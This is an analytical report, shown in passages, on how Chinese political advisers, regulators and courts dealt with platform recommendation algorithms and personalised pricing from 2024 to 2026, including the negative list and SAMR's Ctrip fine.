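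Li called the Provisions a step forward but thought platforms' ranking had outgrown them. She argued that poor information spreads further than it should, and that "information cocoons" (信息茧房) narrow what people see, erode social consensus and inflame disputes on sensitive subjects. Xiong recounts that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described such cocoons in a 2006 book. Sunstein's point was that people choose information that pleases them, and the worry is that algorithms reinforce that choice. Li added that opaque ranking weakens oversight and makes it easier for "erroneous" ideas and "unhealthy" ideology to spread. The newspaper's account includes no measurements to support Li's claims.

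Her main remedy was to give more weight in the ranking to mainstream media, which in China means mainly Party and state outlets. Suppose, for example, that a platform ranks items by the chance that a user will watch to the end, and estimates 8 per cent for an amateur's video and 5 per cent for a newspaper's report. The video ranks first. If the platform doubles the score of every mainstream outlet, the report's score rises to 10 and it moves ahead, though the user is no more likely to watch it.

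Li also wanted shared systems for blocking false or harmful information, and a "positive energy content pool" built from the archives of mainstream media and major cultural companies. Platforms would use their algorithms to help media organisations turn their staff into online celebrities, and influencer agencies would also take part.

Her employer, Shanghai United Media Group, would gain from this, because it competes with amateurs, influencers and commercial publishers for the same audience and extra weight would bring it more readers. Her diagnosis may still be right, but this interest is a reason to want evidence that her proposal would address the problem. Promoting mainstream outlets might bring some variety to a person who watches only pranks. It would also make everyone's feeds more alike, and it would not ensure that people see views they disagree with. Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie,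 who also want a head start for authoritative sources on science, pair it with a tool that would follow an article on a disputed question with good material from another side.

Platforms were already doing much of what she asked. At a forum on 30 March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, said that since 2024 the site had been helping media topics onto its trending list and giving extra weight to original items that media outlets had tagged. *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法* by Li Zhengwei and colleagues (2025) reports that the number of media-hosted topics among the top ten rose by 90 per cent in the second half of 2024. Weighting for "positive energy" was also part of the regulators' campaign of 2024 to 2025, according to a Yicai editorial of September 2026.

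The most original part of Li's plan was a public review panel of NPC deputies, CPPCC members, mainstream media, experts and ordinary users, which would regularly assess platforms' algorithms for fairness, transparency and protection of privacy. The Provisions mention "social supervision" only in general terms (English text in Sidley, 2022), so a standing panel with set criteria would be new. But the panel would need the platforms' data, and the published account does not mention any right to it. Without that data, the panel would see only what appears on its members' phones and could not judge fairness much better than Mr Zhao can. Media groups would also be judging the companies they were asking for traffic.

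### Choice or steering

Zhang and Li both complained that algorithms are black boxes, but they disagreed about whom disclosure should serve. Zhang wanted users to be told how an algorithm works so they could decide whether to keep it. Li wanted algorithms to be "knowable and controllable", with control mostly in the hands of regulators, media organisations and the platforms themselves. She described the reform of ranking as both a contest over ideological ground and a matter of good government. Her plan would involve users through the panel and protect them through stronger consumer and privacy laws, but it would give them no new way to switch the algorithm off.

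The two plans could run side by side. Zhang's button would stop a platform from using a person's history, but the platform could still double a newspaper's score, because that boost depends on the publisher and is the same for everyone. A user who pressed the button to escape manipulation could end up with a feed in which official weighting counts for more, since the personal signals that competed with it would be gone. A complete flow chart of the kind Zhang wanted would have to show that some items appear because their publisher is on a list, though neither member is reported to have asked for that disclosure.

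A local proposal goes further than Li's. According to China Media Project, Chen, a member of the Shanghai CPPCC rather than the national body, asked for AI to automatically identify and review posts and reposts on independent social media accounts.

### Calls in 2026

In March 2026 Li turned to AI in the culture industries, and her recommendations that year did not cover ranking, according to a summary in Xinmin Evening News (新民晚报, 2026). The known call closest to the pricing of Mr Zhao's hotel room came from a senior political adviser and economist at a state think tank, who wanted platforms to make their rules on pricing, recommendation and search ranking more transparent and explainable, according to MLex's *Senior China adviser calls for clearer guardrails on platform pricing, traffic allocation* (2026). It is unclear whether this was a formal proposal, since advisers also give interviews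 and speak in meetings during the session.

In June, Liu Jiaqiang gave a speech to the CPPCC's Standing Committee on behalf of the Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of the smaller legal parties. People's Daily printed extracts (*全国政协十四届常委会第十七次会议大会发言摘编*, People's Daily 2026). A speech of this kind does not by itself start the process that requires an agency to reply.

Liu asked for a dedicated AI law, rules graded by use, and sandboxes in cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Zhang had proposed all three more than two years earlier. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had reported in March 2026 that China's Supreme Court announced AI legislation would move faster, but the law had evidently still not passed when Liu made the request.

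He paid more attention than Zhang to the officials who do the work. He wanted a national technical platform that combines safety testing, risk monitoring and algorithm filing, with specialist posts and regular training for local regulators. This could address one complaint about filing, that the office checks only whether the papers are complete. If the same system held a company's filing and its test results, an official could compare them. Much would depend on who ran the tests, which the extracts do not specify.

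At the same meeting, Jiang Guangping, also speaking rather than submitting a proposal, called for platforms to negotiate their algorithms and work rules with workers, and for a set procedure for appeals by workers.

### How much to disclose

Platforms usually object that their algorithms are trade secrets. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, offers a compromise in *治理算法滥用，核心在于“算法透明”* (Zhao Jingwu 2025). He writes that drivers do not need to know how an engine is made, but they are entitled to know how safe the car is and how much fuel it uses. Platforms should likewise disclose their basic rules and how these affect users, but may keep the technical details secret.

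Zhao Jingwu's second reason for limiting disclosure is that too much information, such as forty pages on a ranking system, can hide what matters. He would restrict the amount and frequency of disclosure to what people need to understand how an algorithm affects their interests. He would also publish explanations of the law alongside it, so that people do not mistake every effect for a serious threat. Those explanations could easily become reassurance written by the companies.

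Zhao Jingwu's comparison with cars is a good one, but it supports a stronger conclusion than he draws from it. Buyers can rely on a car's fuel figure because it comes from a standard test that someone other than the manufacturer can repeat. No such test exists for a hotel app's claim that it does not charge regular customers more. Zhao mentions third-party audits as a promising experiment, and his compromise probably depends on them. Without an audit, users would have to trust the limited information that the platform discloses.

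The need for secrecy is a reason not to publish an algorithm, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an inspector who is bound to confidentiality. The China Consumers Association asked for such access in disputes in 2021. Official policy on explaining algorithms is softer, as SAMR's antitrust guidance of February 2026 only "encourages" platforms to make their algorithms transparent and explainable and to keep full audit records (CCTV, 2026, *算法要透明，平台要尽责*).

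### Why users rarely sue

Liu Xinyu, a partner at the law firm Zhong Lun, told Xinmin Weekly that most court judgments about algorithms come from disputes between companies. A consumer's grievance has to get through three stages, and most do not get through all three.

A user who notices that an app shows them only goods in a certain price range, and resents it, must decide whether the law is on their side and whether they can spare the time to sue. People with jobs usually can't, and few users sue. When one does, the company estimates its chances in court and, if it expects to lose, settles to avoid a judgment. It might offer a customer who overpaid for an air ticket the value of five or even ten tickets, and most people accept.

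These settlements distort the public record because companies have the most reason to settle the strongest claims. The cases that reach judgment may therefore be weaker than average, so a low success rate in court is poor evidence of whether platforms treat their customers fairly.

An enquiry to Liu Xinyu's firm shows how hard these cases are to prove. In 2022 a young woman who had studied law came to the firm about a dance video she had posted. Her videos usually drew a few hundred views, but this one suddenly drew dozens of times as many, along with obscene comments. She suspected that the platform had tagged it as suggestive and pushed it to users who look for such content. The lawyers concluded that the logic, the algorithm and the tag would be hard to obtain as evidence. A lawyer can preserve a web page's code, a chat or a follower count, but a platform's decision to show a video to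 one person and not another leaves no record on the victim's screen.

Consumers sometimes win. Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) reports that a hotel guest who used the travel platform Ctrip, also known as Trip.com, received a refund and compensation totaling nearly 4,800 yuan, in a case often cited as the first of its kind. Although this was a good result for the guest, the sum is trivial for a large company.

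Comparing prices on two phones, the usual home test, has also become less useful. On 13 June 2026, a reporter for the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News used the same long-standing account on a new iPhone 17 and an eight-year-old Honor phone. On the ride-hailing app Didi, a trip of about 35 kilometres cost much the same on both, but a premium car at 101.5 yuan was highlighted on the iPhone's first screen and appeared only on the fourth page on the Honor. On the travel site Qunar, one flight had a final price of 1,039 yuan on the iPhone and 1,030 yuan on the Honor because the discounts differed.

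The newspaper took this as a sign that platforms now discriminate through coupons and ranking rather than the list price. It may be right, but the test cannot establish this because the reporter had newly installed the apps on the Honor and only updated them on the iPhone. Qunar showed a "new customer" offer on the Honor, so the nine yuan could have been a reward for a new installation, unrelated to the price of the phone. Even people in the trade rely on such comparisons. Wang Xiaoye mentions a guesthouse owner, with more than ten brands listed on Ctrip, who usually checks two phones when he books a room for himself.

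Zhang Yi recognised this difficulty in 2024, but none of his reported remedies would give a claimant the missing evidence. Flow charts describe only how a system works in general, and a switch has no effect on what happened before someone used it. Reversing the burden of proof, as the consumers' association had asked three years earlier, would help Mr Zhao more in court. Without that change, only a regulator with the power to demand the platform's records could obtain them.

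## How regulators acted and answered proposals, 2024 to 2026

### Two local answers

An agency's reply is the most direct evidence of what it did with a proposal. In spring 2026 the market regulators of Shanghai and Fujian each issued a reply that deals with algorithms. The proposals they answered came from members of local CPPCC committees and went to local agencies.

Feng Shuai of the Shanghai CPPCC wanted the city to govern online platforms more thoroughly and improve the digital business environment. The Shanghai market regulator replied on 15 May in *对市政协十四届四次会议第0685号提案的答复* (2026) and graded the outcome "resolved or adopted". Much of the reply covers cosmetics inspections and false rumours about companies. On algorithms, the regulator wrote that the city's cyberspace office had run a campaign against typical problems, issued trial compliance guidelines to local platforms and held a meeting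 on a new national list of forbidden practices. The regulator also reported that it had guided platforms to correct 49 problems in their rules and fees.

Feng's suggestions probably had little influence on most of this work. The city's campaign shares its name with a national one that ran from November 2024 to February 2025, and the list came from Beijing in January 2026. Shanghai's market regulator had already published *上海市网络交易平台网络营销活动算法应用指引（试行）*, its guidance on algorithms in online marketing, in November 2021. The officials promised to "fully adopt" Feng's suggestions, but their stated plans on prices were to stop platforms from interfering with merchants' pricing, and they did not mention charging consumers different prices.

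Zhang Tingjun's proposal to the Fujian CPPCC concerned the rights, services and prospects of delivery riders and similar workers. The Fujian market regulator's *关于省政协十三届四次会议第3021号提案的会办意见* (2026), dated 21 April, is its input to the provincial human resources department, not the final answer to Zhang. The regulator reported that it had joined the same national campaign, concentrating on algorithms that harm workers. With the human resources department and the trade unions, it had also brought Meituan and its riders together to discuss the delivery algorithm and social insurance.

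The campaign again predates the proposal, and the meeting with Meituan has no date. Zhang is more likely to have influenced the regulator's plans, which include disclosing how algorithms work, setting reasonable rules for dispatch and penalties, and excusing riders in special circumstances. But these plans also fit a national programme that was already under way. The Communist Party's Society Work Department and other bodies worked on the algorithms of eight major platforms in 2025 and extended the work to 25 in 2026, as Shen Wei reported in *开展平台算法综合治理，维护新就业群体合法权益* (2026).

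By 10 November 2026, 18 companies had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers, according to China Youth Net's *18家重点平台完成算法协商，覆盖新就业形态劳动者超2500万* (2026). Meituan and Taobao's delivery service abolished fines for late orders, and people replaced software in deciding who was at fault. Jiang Guangping had asked for negotiated algorithms and an appeals procedure in his June speech to the CPPCC. The agreements closely resemble his request, but he did not originate the idea, since Fujian had hosted such talks by April.

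A reply from the CAC or SAMR to a national proposal, such as Zhang Yi's or Li Yun's, would be much better evidence. None has been found, though the two agencies probably wrote several.

### The campaign of 2024 to 2025

The CAC and three other departments ran the national campaign. According to Yicai's editorial of September 2026, large platforms responded by adjusting the extra weight for "positive energy", giving users more choice, varying their recommendations and becoming more transparent. The editorial describes the effect as obvious but gives no measurements, and none of the changes it lists concerns prices.

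Greater choice and transparency match what Zhang Yi had asked for in March 2024, eight months before the campaign began, but no known source connects his request to the campaign. The Provisions had required a way to turn recommendations off and a published explanation since 2022, so the departments had a reason to act without his request. Li Yun's call for weighting mainstream content came in March 2025, after the campaign had ended.

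### Three instruments, not one

Chinese authorities issued three instruments on algorithmic pricing in about six weeks, though news reports in January 2026 could leave the impression that they had adopted a single set of rules. None of the three is a law passed by the legislature.

Three agencies released the pricing rules on 20 December 2025, according to *New rules aim for platforms' healthy growth* (Fan and Ouyang, 2025). They had consulted the public from 23 August to 22 September (Wang Nan, *三部门联合出台新规*, 2025). The announcement on 7 January concerned a different text, the Measures on platform rules (Yonnex Li, *China tightens oversight of platform rules to protect merchants, consumers*, 2026). Later that month, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body whose office is the CAC, issued the trial negative list of forbidden algorithmic practices.

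| | Pricing rules | Measures on platform rules | Trial negative list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese title | 互联网平台价格行为规则 | 网络交易平台规则监督管理办法 | 生活服务类平台算法负面清单（试行） |
| Issued by | National Development and Reform Commission, SAMR and CAC | SAMR and CAC | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
| Start | April 2026 | 1 February 2026 | CAC meeting on the trial, 3 February 2026 |
| Subject | How platforms and their merchants set prices | Platforms' service agreements and trading rules | Algorithms for delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and tickets |
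| Main point on prices | Bans hidden price differences based on willingness or ability to pay, preferences or habits | Bans using platform rules to set hidden price differences | Targets algorithmic discrimination, opacity and collusion |

The difference between the two bans in the table matters to Mr Zhao. Article 31 of the Measures (*网络交易平台规则监督管理办法*, SAMR and CAC, 2025) mentions only platform rules, which Article 4 defines as agreements and trading rules drafted in advance for users in general. A company could argue that a model which prices each room separately is not a "platform rule". The pricing rules expressly cover data and algorithms, which leaves much less room for that argument. Xin, in *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*, reported that the Measures bar platforms from using data, algorithms or platform rules to vary prices, and Wang Xiaoye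 attributes this language to both texts, but Article 31 does not mention data or algorithms.

Both texts forbid setting different prices "without the consumer's knowledge" for the same product or service on the same terms. The phrase comes from a 2024 State Council regulation on consumer rights, which Wang quotes. Under Article 21 of the Provisions, the test is instead whether the price difference is unreasonable.

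If the hotel app tells Mr Zhao that his price is 460 yuan "based on your booking history", he knows about the practice, so the company has a defence under the newer texts. He could still argue that the extra 60 yuan is unreasonable under the Provisions. If the app discloses the practice only in a privacy policy that he never opens, it is unclear whether he "knows". Sixth Tone quotes the Chinese news outlet Tide News, which wanted clearer criteria for separating unlawful price discrimination from ordinary promotions.

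Platforms can use coupons to get round the ban. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, told Sixth Tone that platforms might keep one list price for everyone and give new users bigger coupons. Under *互联网平台企业推荐算法管理规范* (Internet Society of China, 2025), an industry standard that took effect in December 2025, platforms that personalise offers should publish how many coupons they give out, who receives subsidies and how large the subsidies are. They should also tell users the real reason they cannot get a coupon, unless it is a trade secret.

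The standard also recommends surveying samples of users to check whether some are treated unfairly, including in the coupons they receive. A regulator could learn more from such a survey than from comparing two phones, if it saw the raw data. But a group standard is not law, and the companies that helped draft this one include operating companies of Alibaba, Meituan, Didi and the travel platform Tongcheng. The trade secret exception would also cover much of the information Mr Zhao wants.

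Some provisions of the three instruments resemble earlier CPPCC requests. The pricing rules promote the publication of rules for dynamic and differential pricing, which is close to Zhang Yi's request that platforms explain how their algorithms work. The senior adviser's March 2026 request for transparent pricing came after the agencies had published these rules. The Measures encourage platforms to seek comments from consumer groups, outside institutions and experts, and let provincial regulators organise expert reviews. This is at best a partial match for Li Yun's proposed public panel, which would have been a standing body that judged the algorithms themselves.

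None of the sources on the three instruments credits a CPPCC member. The published account of changes to the pricing rules refers only to opinions from all sides during the consultation.

### Partial compliance

The CAC called 19 major platforms to a meeting about the negative list of algorithms, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed trial implementation of negative list of algorithms* dates the meeting to 3 February. By early May, 14 platforms had made 63 improvements and 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026).

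Qunar, for example, set up a task force to make prices clearer, curb discrimination against repeat customers and strengthen consent to personalised recommendations. The Yangcheng Evening News reporter's test of the site a month later was inconclusive, which shows that outsiders can hardly check such promises.

In May the CAC found that certain platforms were correcting only some of their problems, or refusing to change until others did, according to Yicai's editorial. Waiting for others makes some commercial sense. If profiling earns a travel app an extra 60 yuan on many bookings, the first company to stop loses income that its rivals keep. A rule that binds all of them should remove this problem, but only if they expect the regulator to punish violations. The CAC announced special inspections and penalties for serious cases.

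Regulators also need data to check what platforms tell them. On 9 July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and eight other departments published opinions on innovation in retail (Zhou Hui, 2026, *事关电商、外卖“内卷”！9部门发文推动平台开放必要算法数据*). The opinions include the goal that platforms open "necessary" algorithm data to regulators in accordance with the law, but officials and companies could disagree about which data are necessary. Article 33 of the Measures is firmer, though it covers only platform rules. It requires companies to supply accurate data and the technical help that regulators need.

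Liu Jiaqiang called for a national technical platform only weeks before the opinions were issued. That left little time for his proposal to influence a text that nine departments had to agree on, and no known source links the two.

### What a hidden price difference can cost a platform

In summer 2026, Guangdong's legislature passed a consumer protection regulation whose Article 12 repeats the ban in the pricing rules almost word for word. According to Wu Xuan's *广东出台新规，向“大数据杀熟”与“霸王条款”说“不”* (2026), regulators can confiscate illegal gains and fine a company between one and ten times that amount. If there are no illegal gains, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan. In serious cases, regulators can suspend the business or revoke its licence.

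These penalties could be heavy in a large case. If an app secretly added 60 yuan to each of 100,000 bookings, and officials counted the whole surcharge as illegal gain, the gain would be 6 million yuan and the fine would be between 6 million and 60 million yuan. To calculate the gain, however, officials would need to know what each customer would have paid without profiling.

Guangdong's penalties add less to national law than these figures suggest. They apply only where other laws set no penalty, and Article 43 of the Measures already refers breaches of the pricing ban to the national consumer protection law, which has the same scale of fines. Article 12 covers only price differences that the consumer does not know about, so Wu goes too far in concluding that platforms may no longer charge different prices for the same thing on the same terms.

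National penalties may rise further. Yicai's editorial reports plans to amend the E-Commerce Law so that regulators can set fines in proportion to a company's business and suspend parts of it. This would partly address Zhang Yi's complaint about the low legal rank of the rules on algorithms. The best-documented call in 2026 for heavier penalties on algorithmic pricing came from Li Dexiang, an NPC deputy, not from the CPPCC. According to Wang, Li said that he and his wife had paid different prices for the same flight and cabin when they bought tickets at the same time on different phones.

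### The Ctrip case

On 25 July 2026 SAMR fined Ctrip 3.521 billion yuan, 7.5 per cent of the company's 2025 sales in China, and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains. The penalty, 5.179 billion yuan in total, was SAMR's largest on a platform since its cases against Alibaba and Meituan in 2021. SAMR also ordered Ctrip to return 122 million yuan in deposits taken from hotels. The figures come from SAMR's announcement, reprinted in Yicai's *滥用市场支配地位实施垄断行为 携程被罚没51.79亿元* (2026).

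The case is easy to mistake for a ruling on big-data price discrimination. Wang wrote before the decision that the investigation also touched on that practice. SAMR's announcement, however, lists two abuses, and both are terms that Ctrip imposed on hotels:

- Ctrip required its "special-tier" hotels to sell online only through Ctrip, in return for the most favourable placement in its app.
- It required other hotels to give it the lowest price on the internet. A "gold-tier" hotel had to undercut its own price on rival platforms by 20 yuan or at least 5 per cent, and a hotel without a label could not charge more on Ctrip than elsewhere, as Xinhua's *让平台经济规范向好* (2026) explains.

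Ctrip's software compared prices across platforms and could lower a hotel's price on Ctrip without the hotel's consent. Hotels that resisted risked a lower ranking, the loss of their label or deductions from their deposits. One Beijing hotel manager told Xinhua that even the front desk had to charge more than the app.

A rule that lowers prices can still harm guests. Suppose a gold-tier hotel charges 400 yuan for a room on a rival platform and 380 on Ctrip. If the rival cuts its commission and the hotel wants to pass on the saving by charging 370 there, it must also drop its Ctrip price to about 350. Ctrip still has the lowest price, so the rival gains little from cutting its commission, and Ctrip has little reason to lower its own.

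According to a guesthouse association in Yunnan province, commissions rose from 8–10 per cent a few years ago to 12–18 per cent. These figures need some caution because the association represents businesses in dispute with Ctrip. Ctrip argued that its terms benefited consumers and stopped hotels from using its marketing while selling more cheaply elsewhere. SAMR replied that short-term prices alone are not enough to determine whether consumers benefit, according to *A Costly Trip* (2026), an analysis of the decision by the law firm Slaughter and May.

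SAMR therefore found that weaker competition among platforms had harmed consumers. It did not find that Ctrip charged one customer more than another for the same room. The price rule concerned differences in a hotel's prices between sites, regardless of which customer was viewing them.

The investigation is still relevant to personalised pricing because SAMR showed that it could inspect a platform's systems. Its staff analysed more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, examined code and consulted technical experts, finishing in about six months. The same methods could reveal which data went into Mr Zhao's 460 yuan. Calculating a platform's gain from personalised pricing would be harder. SAMR confiscated the commission on bookings whose prices Ctrip had lowered, but took nothing for the exclusivity terms because it could not identify the extra bookings they had produced.

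As far as is known, the case began with complaints. SAMR received many reports about Ctrip in 2025, and the market regulators of Guizhou province and the city of Zhengzhou summoned the company in August and September of that year. The law firm Slaughter and May mentions complaints from hotels, industry groups and competitors. Neither the firm nor Xinhua mentions a CPPCC proposal.

Regulators need not rely on antitrust law in future cases about pressure on hotels, because the pricing rules ban any platform, dominant or not, from demanding the "lowest price on the internet". But Slaughter and May put the maximum fine for serious restrictions on merchants at 2 million yuan, less than a thousandth of what Ctrip paid.

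In September 2026 Beijing's market regulator opened investigations into four more travel platforms, Fliggy, Meituan, Tongcheng and Tujia, over high commissions and opaque algorithms, according to Yicai's editorial. Merchants pay the commissions to platforms, while the concern about algorithms could cover how a platform ranks hotels, how it sets prices for guests, or both.
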